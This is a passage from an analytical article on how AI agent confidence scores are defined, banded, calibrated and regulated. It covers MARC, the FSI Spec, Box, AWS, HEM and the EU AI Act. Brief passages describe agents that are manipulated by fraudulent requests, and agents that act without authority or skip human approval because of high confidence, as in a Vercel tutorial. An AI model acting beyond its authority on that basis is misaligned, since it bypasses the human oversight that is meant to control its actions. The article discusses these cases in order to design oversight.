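A doctor might consider a reply "acceptable for its intended use" and still reword it, so the phrase doesn't mean quite the same thing as "accepted without modification." MARC also doesn't specify who decides what is acceptable, although that decision can depend heavily on the reviewer.

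An operator could fix the problem without breaking the format, because MARC allows private fields whose names begin with `x_`, as long as they don't change the meaning of the required ones. One private field could hold the probability that a named type of reviewer accepts the output unchanged, and another the probability that the output is correct.

### Three bands or a number

MARC's bands are low, medium and high. Operators choose the score range for each band, but the ranges can't overlap, and operators have to document them, including whether they vary by task or level of risk.

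A sample record from MARC gives the label "high" to an answer with a confidence of 0.79. Documentation from Box, a document-storage company, gives the label "medium" to an extracted document title with a score of 0.875, because Box's high band starts at 0.90. A program that receives only the word "high" could be dealing with an error rate of one in five or one in twenty. c4tz warns recipients not to assume that another operator's "high" means the same as their own.

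The FSI Agent Governance Framework, a set of specifications for AI agents in regulated finance, also makes bands the default. Its January 2026 *Spec* for capturing confidence and routing outputs allows a numeric score only if the firm can derive it consistently and has calibrated it. Otherwise the firm assigns high, medium or low by rule. The rule can depend on, for example, how many sources support the output, whether they conflict, and whether the agent is giving information or taking an action.

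For the most tightly controlled agents, a high-confidence recommendation goes out with monitoring, a medium-confidence one goes to a reviewer, and a low-confidence one goes to someone more senior or specialised. Some events override the confidence level. For instance, if the system detects an attempt to manipulate the agent, it must block or escalate the output even if confidence is high.

The *Spec* recommends bands partly to avoid false precision. That is reasonable when a firm has no calibrated number, but a firm that releases everything in the high band is still assuming that the band's error rate is low enough. The label would be the same whether reviewers approved 97% of those outputs unchanged or 80%.

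The *Spec* requires monthly or quarterly samples from all three bands. The firm measures how often reviewers approve or correct the sampled outputs and how often high-confidence ones are wrong. Sampling the high band is especially useful because many of its outputs would otherwise never get a review. Readers would learn much more from the measured rates if they appeared next to the band.

### Box: scores tied to accept, verify or review

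Box gives each extracted field a number and a band, and ties each band to an action: accept, verify or review. It doesn't explain how verifying differs from reviewing, and it warns that the score ranges may change as more test data becomes available.

Box measures agreement among answers and lists ways to vary those answers, such as rewording the instructions, changing the order of the fields or requesting only some fields. The response that a customer's software receives includes the score, the band and the model's name, but no calibration error, sample size or date.

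Box doesn't store the scores, so a customer who wants to check them has to save each one with the reviewer's verdict. The customer should also save the score ranges in case Box changes them. Box recommends tracking how often high-confidence values turn out to be correct.

### High confidence is not permission

AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP02 Clear confidence indicators and manipulation warnings* distinguishes two kinds of review. In the *evaluator pattern*, an agent recommends something and a person decides whether the recommendation is right. The agent's confidence is useful here because a low figure suggests a possible mistake. In the *gate pattern*, a person decides whether to allow a risky action before the agent carries it out.

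AWS considers the agent's own confidence less useful in the gate pattern and recommends relying on checks that are independent of the agent, such as policy rules and systems that detect unusual behaviour. Its reason is that the agent wouldn't have proposed the action if it thought it was wrong, which is somewhat overstated, since an agent can propose an action it is only 60% sure about. A stronger reason is that an agent could be 99% likely to have calculated a $5,000 refund correctly and still have no authority to pay it. An agent that has fallen for a fraudulent request could also be very confident.

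A tutorial from the software company Vercel has readers deliberately make this mistake by temporarily letting a program skip approval whenever it classifies a request with a confidence above 0.95. A request to change a public programming interface then goes through without approval because the program's confidence in that classification is above the threshold. The FSI *Spec* avoids this problem by requiring both high confidence and permission under a separate set of rules before an agent can act.

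The score that AWS suggests showing to reviewers measures whether the source material supports the agent's response, which is also different from acceptance or correctness. A response can match an outdated price list perfectly and still be wrong. AWS recommends explaining the score in plain language next to the number, which would help here.

### Definitions that come close to acceptance

None of these specifications defines confidence as the probability that a reviewer will accept an output unchanged. The clearest definition of that kind comes from research, in Sinha and Pandey's bookkeeping predictor.

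The FSI *Spec* provides almost everything a firm would need to estimate the probability that a reviewer will accept an output unchanged. Its reviewers can approve an output as it is, modify it, reject it or escalate it. If they approved 184 of 200 sampled high-band outputs as they were, the firm could report an acceptance probability of 0.92 for that band.

*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), another Internet-Draft, separates unconditional approval from approval with changes. It describes six decisions a person can make when an agent has to stop and wait. In one example, an agent is about to move a patient to the next cycle of chemotherapy, and the oncologist approves but sets a time window. HEM records this as "approve with constraints". A log with only "approved" and "rejected" would probably count it as acceptance without modification.

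Sato also tries to detect approvals given with little review. In another example, a purchasing agent sends 47 requests in 90 minutes. By the fortieth approval, the approver's time per request has fallen from 45 seconds to under three, so the system blocks further approvals for half an hour. Without this kind of check, an operator could add dozens of three-second approvals to a calibration set as if someone had read the requests. HEM still lists the calibration of confidence as an open issue.

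### Where the number may come from

The specifications don't list permitted ways of deriving the number either. MARC leaves the method to whoever builds the system. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) distinguishes a model's probability from confidence in an operation, and allows the latter to combine many inputs, including the clarity of the request, the quality of the data and trust in the provider. It leaves the rules for combining them to a later document, not yet published. The combined score could be good for routing, but it isn't the probability of any event until someone calibrates it against outcomes.

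Products use very different methods, sometimes within the same field:

- In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the author of a software tool sets its initial confidence by hand, and the system then adjusts the figure as results come in.
- Extend's *Confidence scores* describes a document-processing product that is phasing out a score based on token probabilities. One of the suggested replacements measures how reliably the software recognised the text, so it could be high for an invoice number that the agent copied from the wrong line.
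- Bernstein's *Empirical confidence from outcome history* describes software that uses the past success rate of a type of agent on a type of decision. If there are too few outcomes, its routing system can fall back on a fixed value of 0.8, 0.6 or 0.4, depending on the model's general capability.

A 0.8 from Bernstein could therefore summarise hundreds of results or be a constant that a programmer typed in. Even small differences in procedure matter. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, cites a finding that comparisons between confidence scores can change with how researchers measure them, even when the answers and correctness labels stay the same.

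The number of labelled outputs also matters. *Agent-First Tool API* reports an ECE of 0.087 on 20 tasks. If a perfectly calibrated scorer gave all 20 tasks a confidence of 0.8, its ECE would still average about 0.07, because the number of successes would vary by chance. The published figure therefore can't show whether the tool's confidence is well calibrated.

Bernstein returns the number of recorded outcomes with its estimate and gives no estimate when there are fewer than five. Five is a very low minimum. If all five outcomes were successes, the software would return 1.0, but the one-sided 95% lower bound on the success rate would be only 55%. Raising that bound to 95% would take 59 successes and no failures. Operators can raise the minimum.

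### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act is the most likely source of a legal duty to report confidence, but Articles 13 to 15 don't seem to impose one. They apply only to high-risk systems, which would probably include an agent that screens job applicants but not one that files invoices.

These articles do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, published in the EU's Official Journal in July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, amended the Act. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the changes include a delay to the part of the Act that contains all three articles. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products.

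**Article 13** covers the information given to organisations that use a system. According to the European Commission's summary, *Article 13*, the aim is to let them understand the system's outputs and use them appropriately. In the copy that the law firm Mishcon de Reya published in 2025, before the amendments, the article requires the instructions to state the level of accuracy, including its metrics, against which the provider tested the system.

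Article 14 covers human oversight. In its original 2024 wording, the people who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output correctly and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. Sato reads this as a requirement to prevent over-reliance, which goes further than the wording.

**Article 15**, also in the 2024 wording, requires an appropriate level of accuracy and has the provider declare that level in the instructions.

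A provider could apparently satisfy the accuracy provisions by declaring that a system was right on 90% of test cases, without giving a probability for any individual output. But if the system displays one, the provider would probably have to explain it, because a person who doesn't know which event 0.9 refers to can't interpret the output correctly.

A proposal by Frohnapfel and colleagues is the closest attempt *Beyond accuracy* identifies to connect the accuracy rules to individual outputs. They suggest information that providers could supply about cases where different models make conflicting predictions about the same person. Their proposal is not a legal requirement.

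More detailed rules could still come from technical standards. A system that follows the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. According to the European Parliament, only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, and it concerns quality management. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025) argues that general criteria are hard to write because the Act covers so many technologies and uses. A future standard may therefore let each industry decide how to treat confidence figures.

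### An example record

The record below is an invented example for a bookkeeping agent. The third column gives the closest published support for each field, and the last column shows whether any specification or product discussed here requires that field in every record.

| Field | Example value | Closest support | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported event | The reviewer approves the entry and changes nothing | Sinha and Pandey; MARC's `confidence_target` | Partly, by MARC |
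| Reviewer role | The client's bookkeeper, who does not see the probability | The FSI *Spec*, which logs the reviewer's decision | No |
| Probability | 0.93 | MARC; Bijux | Yes, by both |
| Method | Decision trees, then isotonic regression, version 3 | The FSI *Spec*'s optional list of confidence factors | No |
| Calibration set and date | Randomly chosen entries, reviewed July to September 2026 | MARC's optional `calibration_profile` | No |
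| Sample size | 600 test entries scored between 0.90 and 0.95 | Bernstein | Only by Bernstein |
| Measured error | Average score 0.93, accepted 0.91 (95% interval 0.88 to 0.93) | Jiang and colleagues; the FSI *Spec*'s calibration reports | No |
| Scope | Invoices under $5,000 from existing clients, agent version 4.2 | *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* | No |
| Expiry | 31 December 2026, or any earlier change to the model, instructions or review screen | MARC's advice to recheck calibration after major changes | No |
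| Status | Calibrated (the alternative is "not calibrated") | Bernstein's "insufficient data" flag | Only by Bernstein |

The probability is the only field that more than one of these sources requires. MARC only partly requires the *reported event*, because it doesn't separate correctness from acceptance. The *reviewer* field gives a role instead of a name, since the figure should describe a kind of review. Sinha and Pandey also warn against using data on reviewers' behaviour to assess individuals without checking how their decisions turned out.

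The *measured error* comes from entries with scores close to 0.93, because an average over all scores could hide a problem there. Reviewers accepted 546 of the 600 test entries, or 91%. The average score was two points higher, a difference that could just about be due to chance. A single figure labelled "calibration" would be harder to use. The *Slot* in REVAISE, a schema for recording AI assistance, has such a field, but a value of 0.04 there could be an expected calibration error (ECE) or some other measure. Jiang and colleagues include the choice of bins in their reporting checklist so readers know how an ECE was calculated.

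The *scope* field matters when the agent gets new kinds of work. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) describes a way to adjust confidence for a new population without labels, but the method still needs labelled outputs from that population before anyone adopts the adjusted score. The *expiry* field matters because a confidence figure can go out of date, as can a trust score for a whole agent. An early version of *AGTP-TRUST* (Hood, 2026) covers how to state that such a trust score is fresh.

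Most of these values are the same for thousands of entries, so the operator can store them once under an identifier, which is the purpose of MARC's `calibration_profile`. Each entry then needs only its probability, its status and that identifier. Another company that receives the record should still check it, because a MARC record is only a claim by its issuer.

Suppose the agent now gets an invoice from a new client, which is outside the stated scope. The status becomes "not calibrated" and the probability field stays empty. If the field held 0.5, the fallback that Bernstein's documentation suggests when there isn't enough data, the value would look like a measured success rate of 50%.

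MARC only partly allows for this case. If the agent passes the invoice to a person, `post_answer_confidence` can be empty. If the agent answers, the field must contain a number, whether or not it is calibrated. In both cases the record must include a band, and "unknown" isn't one of the options.

The agent can still keep its raw score in a separate field. As Chatrath and colleagues point out, a routing score only has to rank cases, so the operator could use the raw score to decide which of the new client's invoices a bookkeeper should check first.
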